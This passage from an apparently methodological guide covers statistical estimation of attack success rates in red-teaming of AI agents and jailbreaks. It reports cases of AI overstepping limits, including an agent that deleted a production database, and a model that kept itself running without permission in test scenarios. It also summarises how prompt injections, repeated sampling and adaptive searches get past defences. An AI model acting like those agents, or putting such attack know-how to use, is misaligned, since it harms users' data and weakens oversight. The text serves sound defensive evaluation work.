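The matched control removes part of the risk, because a repair that simply made harm easier should make the control harmful too. On five repaired replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in 5 to 10 of 10 incident runs each, while all 100 control runs were harmless. These results are good evidence that the hazard in those builds is dangerous, but they can't show that the repaired hazard is still the one in the report. The repairs also seem to have gone beyond the stated rule. Eight of the 16 worked only after builders added a product detail that the report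 had left out, such as a chat window that automatically loads images and so sends data to the attacker. Such details may well be accurate, but someone has to look them up outside the report.

The 89% is therefore best read as the share of incidents that ROGUE-AI could eventually make happen with some model. The rates of 18% to 33% are safer to use because they come from runs before these repairs. A red team that repairs its own scenarios could avoid the problem by freezing the repaired version and counting only new runs. It should also inspect its successes as closely as its failures. When Wang and colleagues did so, they found seven reproduced cases that lacked a control differing from the test only in the hazard. Five of these were rated as supported. In two other supported cases, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm.

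As another check, a different model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall share of harmful runs was almost the same, at 11 of 30 in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old. But the two versions matched on whether the harm recurred in only 6 of the 11 incidents. The result for a single incident evidently depends a lot on how the builder fills the gaps in the incident report.

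### What a replication leaves unknown

ROGUE-AI was written without access to the companies' logs, so it can't establish what happened inside their systems. There is good evidence that development and production shared a database in the Replit incident, because the company's chief executive responded by separating them. How the data came to be deleted is less certain. ROGUE-AI describes a routine test wiping it, but neither Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* nor Fortune's article mentions a test suite. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "ran database commands without permission", and Fortune adds that the agent blamed panic over empty query results. An agent's account of itself is weak evidence, but ROGUE-AI may still describe a different accident with the same hazard.

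A replication also can't show how often the hazard occurs in deployment, because it puts the hazard into every incident run. Suppose one software project in 1,000 has tests that wipe its live database, and an agent runs those tests in half of its sessions on such projects. Across all projects, the harm would occur in 0.05% of sessions. The replication can estimate how often the agent runs the tests, but estimating how many projects have such tests requires data from real projects.

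Commercial products may also behave differently from ROGUE-AI's simple harness. When two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, attempted ten of the destructive tasks, each caused harm in only one, by deleting cloud files. In the Replit task, both stopped to ask for permission.

A failed replication does not disprove a report. ROGUE-AI never reproduced 12 of its cases. Seven of them involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and their reports described the harmful command but little of the conversation that led to it.

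### Shrinking a failing case

Once a team knows that a scenario causes harm, it can find out which parts are necessary by removing some and running it again. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this for ordinary software and called it delta debugging. It works as follows:

1. Split the failing input into two parts and test each alone. If one still fails, keep it and start again.
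2. If neither fails, split the input into smaller parts. Test each part alone, then test the input with each part removed.
3. Keep any smaller version that fails, and continue from there. If none does, split more finely.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear.

The result isn't necessarily the smallest failing input, since the failure might still occur if two elements were removed together. The method also assumes that the failure doesn't occur once everything is removed, so a team should measure its no-attack baseline first. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a version of the Mozilla browser that crashed after 95 recorded user actions while printing a page of 896 lines. The method cut these to three actions and one line in 139 automatic tests. *DDOR* (2026) used delta debugging to find the smallest fragment of a prompt that makes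 a language model refuse a harmless request.

A shrunken case can show a different failure from the original. In one of Zeller's examples, a random input to a text-formatting program shrank to a few characters if any crash counted, but to more than 50 if the crash had to happen at the same place in the program. For the email attack, the state check should require the right code and the right recipient at every step, rather than accept any unwanted message.

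Delta debugging normally tests each candidate once, which doesn't work when outcomes are random. Suppose the attack succeeds in 30% of runs and team A removes a newsletter that has no effect. The attack will fail in a single run 70% of the time, and the algorithm will then wrongly mark the newsletter as necessary. Nine runs would give a 96% chance of at least one success. That many runs are enough to show that the attack can still work, but far too few to show that its success rate has stayed the same.

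Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the method to an elevator controller and a mobile robot, both of which behaved differently from run to run. They ran each shortened test 30 times and used Fisher's test to check that it failed about as reliably as the original. A second test compared the failures themselves. However, finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two rates are equal. For example, a fall from 9 successes in 30 runs to 3 in 30 narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold, even though the rate has dropped by two thirds.

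Repetition also makes the process slow. For an input with 16 parts, Zeller's formulas give at most eight tests in the easiest case and 304 in the worst, or 240 to 9,120 runs at 30 runs per test. Valle and colleagues saved time by running each candidate once and repeating it only if the original failure didn't appear. This works best for frequent failures. With a rare attack, one chance success could lead the algorithm to keep a version that rarely works.

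In the elevator tests, the shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. That helps a developer looking for the fault, but a red team can't use the success rate of a shortened attack as the rate for the full inbox. It should test both versions in new runs, because the search tends to keep candidates that did well by chance.

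## Estimating an attack success rate from repeated runs

A team that reruns an attack gets a count, such as 6 successes in 20 runs, and has to estimate the attack's success rate from it. The simplest model treats the runs as independent, each succeeding with the same probability *p*. Under this model, the best single estimate of *p* is 30%, but another 20 runs of the same attack could easily produce 4 successes or 8.

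### How different are six and one?

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated experiments, gives a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook formula takes the observed share p̂ from *n* runs and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The textbook 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell-shaped curve. The approximation is poor when there are few draws. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, some intervals extended above 100% or had zero width.

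They recommend the Wilson interval instead, which contains every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share when the standard error is calculated from *p* itself:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Successes | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 (team A) | 10% to 50% | 15% to 52% |
| 1 of 20 (team B) | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
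| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For team B it gives almost the same range, 1.2% to 23.8%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook formula for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller mainly about sets of a few hundred or fewer. A red team that has run one scenario 20 times should use the Wilson interval.

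The teams' intervals overlap between 15% and 24%, so a single success rate could plausibly have produced both counts. A two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that if both teams had the same success rate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. Fisher's test is conservative with small counts. Pearson's chi-squared test without a small-sample correction gives 0.04, so whether the result falls below the usual 5% threshold depends on which test is used.

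Team B therefore can't say that it either refuted or confirmed team A's rate. Each team would need roughly 40 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 5% with Fisher's test.

### What a row of failures can rule out

If an attack has success rate *p*, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A team that has seen only failures can look for the highest rate that would still give such a row at least a 5% chance:

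upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. This is lower than the 16% in the table because the bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error at the top of the range. For larger samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the bound.

The same calculation shows how many runs a team needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success:

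| True success rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These run counts are enough to discover an attack but not to estimate its success rate precisely. If a team sees one success in 59 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 0.3% to 9%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, includes several attack success rates of zero. Reflection tested its own model and ten others on an adapted version of AgentDojo, and no attack on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 949 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3%. However, they combine only 97 user tasks with a smaller set of attackers' goals. If episodes with the same user task always ended the same way, there would be only 97 independent observations, and the bound would be about 3%. Every episode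 also used the same attack template. The report accordingly warns that 0.00% doesn't mean a zero failure rate against other attacks or environments.

### Scenarios, repeats and attack searches

Attack results vary for at least three reasons, and repeating one part of an experiment reduces only the uncertainty from that part. The same planted text in the same inbox can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Some scenarios are easier to attack than others, because the user's request, the tools or the attacker's goal differ. And a red team that repeats its search for an attack may find a text that works much better or worse.

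*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, searched for attacks four times with different random seeds, and tested each resulting attack six times. In the main search method, one language model writes attacks and refines them based on the target's responses. One version of this method produces a separate text for each scenario, while the other produces a reusable wrapper that can go around any attacker's goal.

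Against GPT-5, the separate texts and the wrappers had almost the same average success rate, 4.5% and 4.7%. But the separate texts broke about 14% of the scenarios at least once, and the wrappers broke 30%. Dividing the average rate by the share of scenarios broken gives the average rate among the broken ones, which was about 32% for the separate texts and 16% for the wrappers. Reporting only the overall average would hide the fact that the wrappers worked in more scenarios but less reliably.

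The paper describes the 14% and 30% figures as success rates within four attempts. But four single runs with an average success rate of 4.7% could break at most 18.8% of scenarios. An "attempt" must therefore include all six tests of an attack, so the attacker effectively had 24 tries at each scenario.

The separate texts came from 320 searches, four for each of the 80 scenarios, while the wrappers came from only four searches in total. A fifth wrapper could therefore have done much better or worse. Running more tests on the same four wrappers would not show how much the results depend on luck in the search.

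The number of findings from a run can depend considerably on luck. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent built on GPT-4o-mini with an automated search that keeps an archive of situations it has reached and explores further from them. They compared two versions of the search, using five random seeds for each. Individual runs produced between 0 and 16 findings. The simpler version averaged 1.8 findings per seed and the more detailed one 4.6, but one seed accounted for 16 of the detailed version's 23 findings. Its other four seeds averaged 1.75, almost the same as the simpler version's average.

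In this study, a finding is only an alert from a detector, and the researchers estimate that 70–90% of alerts across their experiments were false. The spread is therefore a better measure of how much alerts vary than of how much real attacks vary. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that averages settled after three or four seeds, but they tried the seeds in only one order. With a standard deviation of 6 findings, the average of four seeds still has a standard error of 3.

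Their own results show how a single seed can mislead. They report that giving the search extra rewards for promising behaviour cut its findings from 16 to 1, but they tested this with only one seed, the same one that had produced the unusually high 16. Even if the rewards had no effect, a more typical second run could account for much of the drop.

### When 200 runs count as 30

Suppose a red team runs ten email scenarios 20 times each and the attack succeeds in 40 of the 200 runs. If all 200 runs were independent and had the same success rate, the Wilson interval would be 15% to 26%. But runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes, so the twentieth run of one scenario adds less information about email attacks in general than the first run of a new one.

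Statisticians describe this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For attacks, it is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between the scenarios' success rates. If all scenarios have the same rate, ρ is 0. If each scenario either always breaks or never does, ρ is 1. With *m* runs in each scenario, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

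design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 200 runs then carry about as much information as 30 independent runs, and the interval widens to roughly 10% to 37%.

This correction applies when the team wants to draw conclusions about scenarios beyond the ten it tested. If it cares only about those ten, perhaps because they are the exact tasks its product performs, the differences between them are part of what it is measuring, and more repeats will keep making the estimate more precise.

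Language-model evaluations often have the same problem, because several questions can share a source. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for these groups. The clustered standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered standard errors, including for repeated runs of the same item.

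Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well the design effect predicts real results. One test used school mathematics problems, with many variants generated from each template and a ρ of about 0.74. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With the ten-template sets, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

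The simple formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the measured increase was 3.5-fold. Most of the gap disappeared once the calculation accounted for Qiu having drawn the templates from a limited pool. Clustering mattered much less for software issues, where ρ was about 0.04 and 40 issues from two projects gave about as much information as 26 issues chosen at random.

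A test with few groups provides little information about its own clustering. When Qiu calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups from the tested set, they contained the true score 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were unreliable in small samples. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly gave much better coverage, between 93% and 98%. A red team with five scenarios could likewise use a ρ estimated from earlier tests of similar scenarios.

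Another test in the Beam report shows how few scenarios a rate can be based on. Reflection placed its model in situations where it could keep itself running without permission, using three scenarios and 20 automated audits of each. After removing invalid audits, it reported that the model did so at a rate of 0.3. Every case came from one scenario, so the model must have done it in most audits of that scenario and in no audits of the other two. Hundreds more audits of the same three scenarios would reveal little about what the model would do in a fourth.

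### Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeats

For a fixed number of runs, more scenarios give a more precise average than more repeats. With 200 runs and a ρ of 0.3, the options compare as follows:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 30 |

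The table does not include the cost of building scenarios. If a new scenario costs as much as *C* runs, the most economical number of runs per scenario is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ), a standard result from survey sampling. With ρ at 0.3, that is about 5 runs if a scenario costs as much as 10 runs, and about 11 if it costs as much as 50.

Repeats soon bring diminishing returns. In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average by a third. Asking four times reduces it by half, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. Even unlimited repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

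Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature to get more consistent results. In a simple version of the same example with one-token answers, temperature 0 turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. Repeated answers to the same question then always agree, but the variance between questions triples.

A team still needs repeated runs for several purposes. If a finding concerns one scenario, the team can measure its success rate only by running that scenario repeatedly. Estimating ρ requires at least two runs in many of the scenarios. To learn what a persistent attacker could achieve, the team has to measure how the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

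One reasonable plan for 200 runs is to run 50 scenarios twice each, then use the other 100 runs on the five that matter most, with 20 new runs each. The first 100 runs would give an average rate and an estimate of ρ. If the team picks the five because their attacks succeeded in the first stage, it should leave those early successes out when it estimates their individual rates, because some of them were luck. Reflection took a similar precaution in another of its tests, drawing 30 responses for each condition, using 18 to decide which questions to keep, and scoring only the other 12.

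### Any-of-k and all-of-k rates

If an attacker makes *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The any-of-k rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The all-of-k rate is the share in which every one of them does, and a single scenario's chance of this is *p*ᵏ. Two sets of ten scenarios can have the same average success rate but very different any-of-k and all-of-k rates:

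| Set of ten scenarios | Average rate for one attempt | Any-of-10 rate | All-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | Practically 0% |
| One always breaks and nine never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first set, a persistent attacker will probably break most of the scenarios, so the developer needs a general defence. In the second, repeated attempts don't help the attacker, and the developer can concentrate on one scenario. Putting the 10% average into the formula gives 65% for both sets. If the attempts within each scenario are independent, this shortcut gives the highest any-of-k rate possible for a given average, and the real rate is lower if success rates differ between scenarios.

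A team should therefore calculate the any-of-k rate for each scenario separately and then average the results. If it has run a scenario *n* times and seen *c* successes, it can use the following estimator, which Qiu credits to Chen and colleagues (2021):

any-of-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *n* the team has made. The fraction is the share of these groups that contain only failures, so the estimator gives the share that contain at least one success. For team A, with 6 successes in 20 runs and *k* set to 5, the fraction is 2,002/15,504, and the any-of-5 rate is 87%. For team B, the rate is 25%.

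The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many batches equals the true any-of-k rate. Using the observed share as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives 83% for team A and 23% for team B, but this method's estimates are slightly too low on average. The corresponding estimator for the all-of-k rate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), which for two attempts gives about 8% for team A and 0% for team B.

An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. Putting the ends of the teams' Wilson intervals into the formula gives an any-of-5 range of 54% to 97% for team A and 4% to 74% for team B. When *k* equals the number of runs, *n*, the estimator can only give 0% or 100%. For a larger *k*, the team has to assume something about how further attempts would behave. In Qiu's mathematics test, the widened intervals that worked well for single attempts contained the true any-of-16 score only 76% of the time with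 ten templates.

The any-of-k rate suits a developer who worries about persistent attackers, since the agent is safe only if it resists every attempt. The all-of-k rate shows how reliably an attack works, which matters to a team that wants to use the attack as a regression test. For ordinary tasks, by contrast, a user who needs the agent to succeed every day cares about its all-of-k rate.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Patch-to-PoC*, although their agent does the attacking and nobody plants instructions for it. They had the agent try to trigger each of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities in two separate runs. It triggered 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, with 63 triggered in at least one run and 45 in both. If every vulnerability had the average success rate of 54%, the expected numbers would be about 79 in at least one run and 29 in both.

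These figures also give an estimate of ρ. The share triggered twice, 0.45, estimates the average of *p*², and subtracting the square of the average rate, 0.54², leaves a variance of about 0.16 between the vulnerabilities. The total variance of a single outcome is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25, so ρ is about 0.64. Pu and colleagues then repeatedly reran the cases that had failed both times. The third run added one success, bringing the total to 64 of the 100, and later runs added none.

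### CAISI's 25 attempts

In CAISI's experiment, the average success rate likewise rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

CAISI observed a success rate of 57% at first and 80% after 25 attempts. No single per-attempt rate can explain both numbers. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, all 25 attempts would fail less than once in a billion times, and the success rate after 25 attempts would be essentially 100%. For that rate to be 80%, each attempt would need only about a 6% chance of success, far below the initial 57%. Some attacks must have worked most of the time, while others had very little chance of working even after many attempts.

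In CAISI's results, some tasks succeeded well over 57% of the time and others much less often. The harm also varied, but an average over the five tasks gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked often and could enable further attacks. Data theft worked less often, but CAISI argues that its consequences are too serious to ignore.

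These figures cover only five tasks, so they are a poor guide to the average for other tasks. They are much better evidence that one attempt can understate what a persistent attacker could do, since the average rose by 23 points without any change to the model.

### Are repeated attempts independent?

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that a failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. This is reasonable for fresh runs of a known scenario with a known *p*, but less so when *p* is unknown, because each failure is then evidence that the attack doesn't work well in this scenario. Sending the same text again doesn't change its underlying success rate, but a new text may have a different one.

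In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) measured how independent repeated attempts are by sending 174 prompts twice each to a small open-weight Qwen model. They calculated a dispersion ratio, which compares the variation between prompts with the variation that independent attempts would produce. The ratio was 1.24, compared with 1 for independent attempts, and they describe the attempts as close to independent.

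That description is too generous, because the team sampled each prompt only twice. With two samples per prompt, the design effect is 1 + ρ, so the ratio can't exceed 2, and 1.24 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.24. If the team had sent each prompt 20 times, the same ρ would have given a design effect of about 5.6, and 200 attempts would have been equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that ten independent attempts using the most successful type of attack, which worked in 12 of 24 samples, would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time. If the attacker instead sends one prompt ten times, the estimate falls to 93.6%, with an interval from 82.2% to 98.9%. The chance that every attempt fails rises 16-fold, from 0.4% to 6.4%. They tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter model on one kind of task and didn't keep the raw samples. Their result is a reason to measure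 the correlation ρ in other systems rather than reuse their value.

### What developers report for many attempts

Developers can show how persistence affects attack success by publishing success rates for several numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covered one, ten and a hundred attempts. The Beam report instead combines a rate per attempt with a rate per scenario.

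The Beam figures come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection's report gives two measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. It indicates how often an attack lands.
- The break rate is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. It indicates whether a determined attacker can find at least one attack that works.

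The break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, with *k* as high as 200. For indirect prompt injection, Gray Swan took 85 records of real work by coding agents and personal assistants and replayed each from the point where an attacker could plant text. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios. In the tests on biological and chemical weapons, attempts also rarely succeeded, and fewer than half of the scenarios had a successful attempt.

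A low attack success rate is compatible with a high break rate because each scenario is attacked 200 times. If attempts were independent and every scenario had the same chance of success on each one, a success rate of 0.35% would be enough to break half of the scenarios, and a rate of 1% would break 87%.

Shade's attempts aren't independent, however. It adapts its attacks and deliberately explores many approaches that fail, so its success rate per attempt depends partly on how it searches. An attacker that explored less could have a higher success rate per attempt but break fewer scenarios. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against Claude models, so Reflection advises caution when comparing results across models.

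The pooled success rate also depends on when the attacker stops searching. Suppose an attacker breaks one scenario on the first attempt and stops, then fails 200 times on a second scenario. Pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 1 in 201, or about 0.5%, while the break rate (the share of scenarios broken) is 50%. The pooled rate is so low because the easier scenario contributes only one attempt. Readers need to know whether the search continued after a success to interpret the pooled rate.

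The same report shows how much a measured attack success rate can depend on the test. In Reflection's own AgentDojo-based test, which used one fixed attack template and one attempt per scenario, attacks on Beam succeeded 3.1% of the time. From that number alone, a reader might conclude that prompt injection was a minor problem for the model, but Shade could break most of its scenarios with 200 adaptive attempts. A single attempt with a fixed text could not have revealed this. The scenarios and harnesses also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone.

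## When two attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates can be accurate and still mislead when compared. Reflection measured a 3.1% rate for Beam using one attempt per scenario, so that rate can't show whether Beam is safer than a model that another team attacked 200 times per scenario. Developers make such comparisons whenever they test a fix or choose a model, so they need to know which differences between two tests matter.

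### What a rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, treats a published attack success rate as an estimate. A team tests a sample of attacker goals to draw conclusions about a wider set of goals and about future runs. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. In red teaming, the threat model determines the estimand by specifying what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and what they know and may use. Defining the estimand also requires a rule for combining attempts, such as counting a goal as achieved if at least one of 50 attempts succeeds.

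The first condition for comparing two rates, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands (the quantities being estimated) must make sense to compare. They illustrate this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Before calling the new treatment better, researchers would check that chance can't explain the gap and consider side effects and cost. But if the 65% were the share still alive after two years and the 40% the share alive after three, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients were enrolled.

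The second condition is measurement validity: each rate must measure its own estimand accurately. To extend the analogy, suppose the researchers follow both groups for three years but lose touch with many patients on the new treatment and count them all as alive. The two quantities are now comparable, but the measurement for the new treatment is wrong. In red teaming, the same problem occurs when a judge makes more mistakes on one model's output than on another's.

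Running the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in both versions. Different procedures can give comparable results. A test for toxic language in Canada needs separate English and French versions, and their results are comparable if both use the same definition of toxic language. A red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need comparable results.

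### 392 attempts against one

One of the paper's main examples is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one called GCG. The two methods worked as follows:

- GCG searched for 500 steps for a string of characters to add to each harmful request. The researchers then generated one response with the final string and judged it.
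- Generation Exploitation left the request alone and varied settings such as the temperature. The researchers generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one.

The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, and the 89% how often at least one of 392 succeeds. By the any-of-*k* formula, a success rate of 0.6% per response would be enough to produce the 89% if all requests had the same chance and the responses were independent. So the two figures can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using strings from different steps of its search.

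They also tested whether the settings or the number of attempts explained the high rate. For each of 100 requests, they drew 49 responses under every setting. On the 13B model, about 20% of single responses succeeded under nearly all settings, with a clear change only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave requests that had almost never worked a small chance, which 49 attempts turn into a likely success. The settings mattered more on the smaller 7B model, where the rate for single responses also rose with temperature.

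Repeating a plain request many times can therefore produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 attempts per request but trying the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable.

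The 83% may be too high. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified requests to the same model 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. When they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, every request succeeded at least once. The share of requests that did so was 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a language model that followed detailed criteria. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier that gave the 80% and sampled responses at a much higher temperature, so a stricter judge might reduce their figure considerably.

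A new attack should still have to achieve a higher success rate than the unmodified request, given the same number of attempts. For an agent, the equivalent baseline is a plain planted message, repeated as many times as the sophisticated attack is tried.

### Harmful requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests on the first attempt, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. With rates this high, either the models were very unsafe or the requests weren't very harmful.

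Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Several merely asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate in this category is therefore poor evidence that models readily help with political misuse. Categories are also hard to compare because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty, so those in one category may be much easier than those in another.

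Agent tests can have the same weakness. If one benchmark consisted mostly of tasks like sending the harmless email in CAISI's tests, and another mostly of stealing login codes, their average attack success rates would measure different kinds of failure.

Judge errors can also make equal success rates look different. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the outputs from each correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%.

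### The same text in a different place

AgentDojo and most similar tests plant the attack in data that a tool returns. An attacker may also be able to write the tool's description, which the agent reads before choosing a tool. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank in the same order when the attack moves from the returned data to the description.

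In one experiment, agents built on 13 models had access to a tool that the attacker controlled. The same planted text was added to the tool's output in one condition and to the tool's description in the other. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the harness and the success check stayed the same, and the temperature was 0. The 6,830 runs covered all four AgentDojo environments.

Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two tests (45%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 53%). If the two rankings had been unrelated, about 39 pairs would have changed order. GPT-4.1's attack success rate fell from 54.9% with the text in the output to 6.8% with it in the description, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 8.8% to 74.6%. A buyer choosing between these two models would have picked a different one depending on which test they saw.

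The average effect was smaller than these cases suggest. Sakib and colleagues calculated how much each model's rate would rise if they counted the worse of the two places instead of the output alone. The mean increase was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the mean increase was 2.1 points. The published results for each model show that 16 of the 35 reversals involve at least one of these two models. Among the other 11 models, 19 of the 55 pairs, about a third, still changed order.

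The comparison within each model is convincing because only the location of the planted text changed. The comparison between models is weaker because the number of runs in one environment ranged from 25 for some models to 105 for others, so the models didn't all face the same scenarios. Sakib and colleagues also used only one main template for the planted text. In a small replication with four new scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 were each more vulnerable to text in the same location as before, but Llama 3.3 70B switched from being more vulnerable to text in the output to being more vulnerable to text in the description.

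A defence's effect can also depend on where the attack text appears. On three models in the banking environment, repeating the user's request after the tool output reduced the attack success rate from 18.1% to 10.4% when the text was in the tool output, but the rate rose from 51.1% to 54.6% when the text was in the tool description. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped every attack in both places, but the agents completed only 27% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 65% without a defence.

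A team can find the place where a model is weaker by testing only some scenarios in both places. For each model and environment, Sakib and colleagues tried a few scenarios in both places, then tested the rest only in the place where the model did worse. Five scenarios were enough to recover about 73% of the increase they would have found by testing every scenario in both places.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

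A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that a team runs unchanged against every system. An adaptive attacker studies a particular system and revises the attack until it works. The two can produce very different attack success rates for the same model.

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but in CAISI's experiment, tailored attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed these attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment and tested them on Workspace tasks they had set aside. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they didn't depend on details of Workspace.

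The model stayed the same, so the rise reflects a change in the attacks. The rise also doesn't show how much safer the new version was than the old one. Measuring that would require attacks tailored to the old version too, and CAISI doesn't report any.

Published defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Their methods included automated searches that rewrote an attack after each failure, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two defences that only change the prompt, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% with automated search. The rate for PIGuard, a filter, was somewhat lower, at 71%.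 Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

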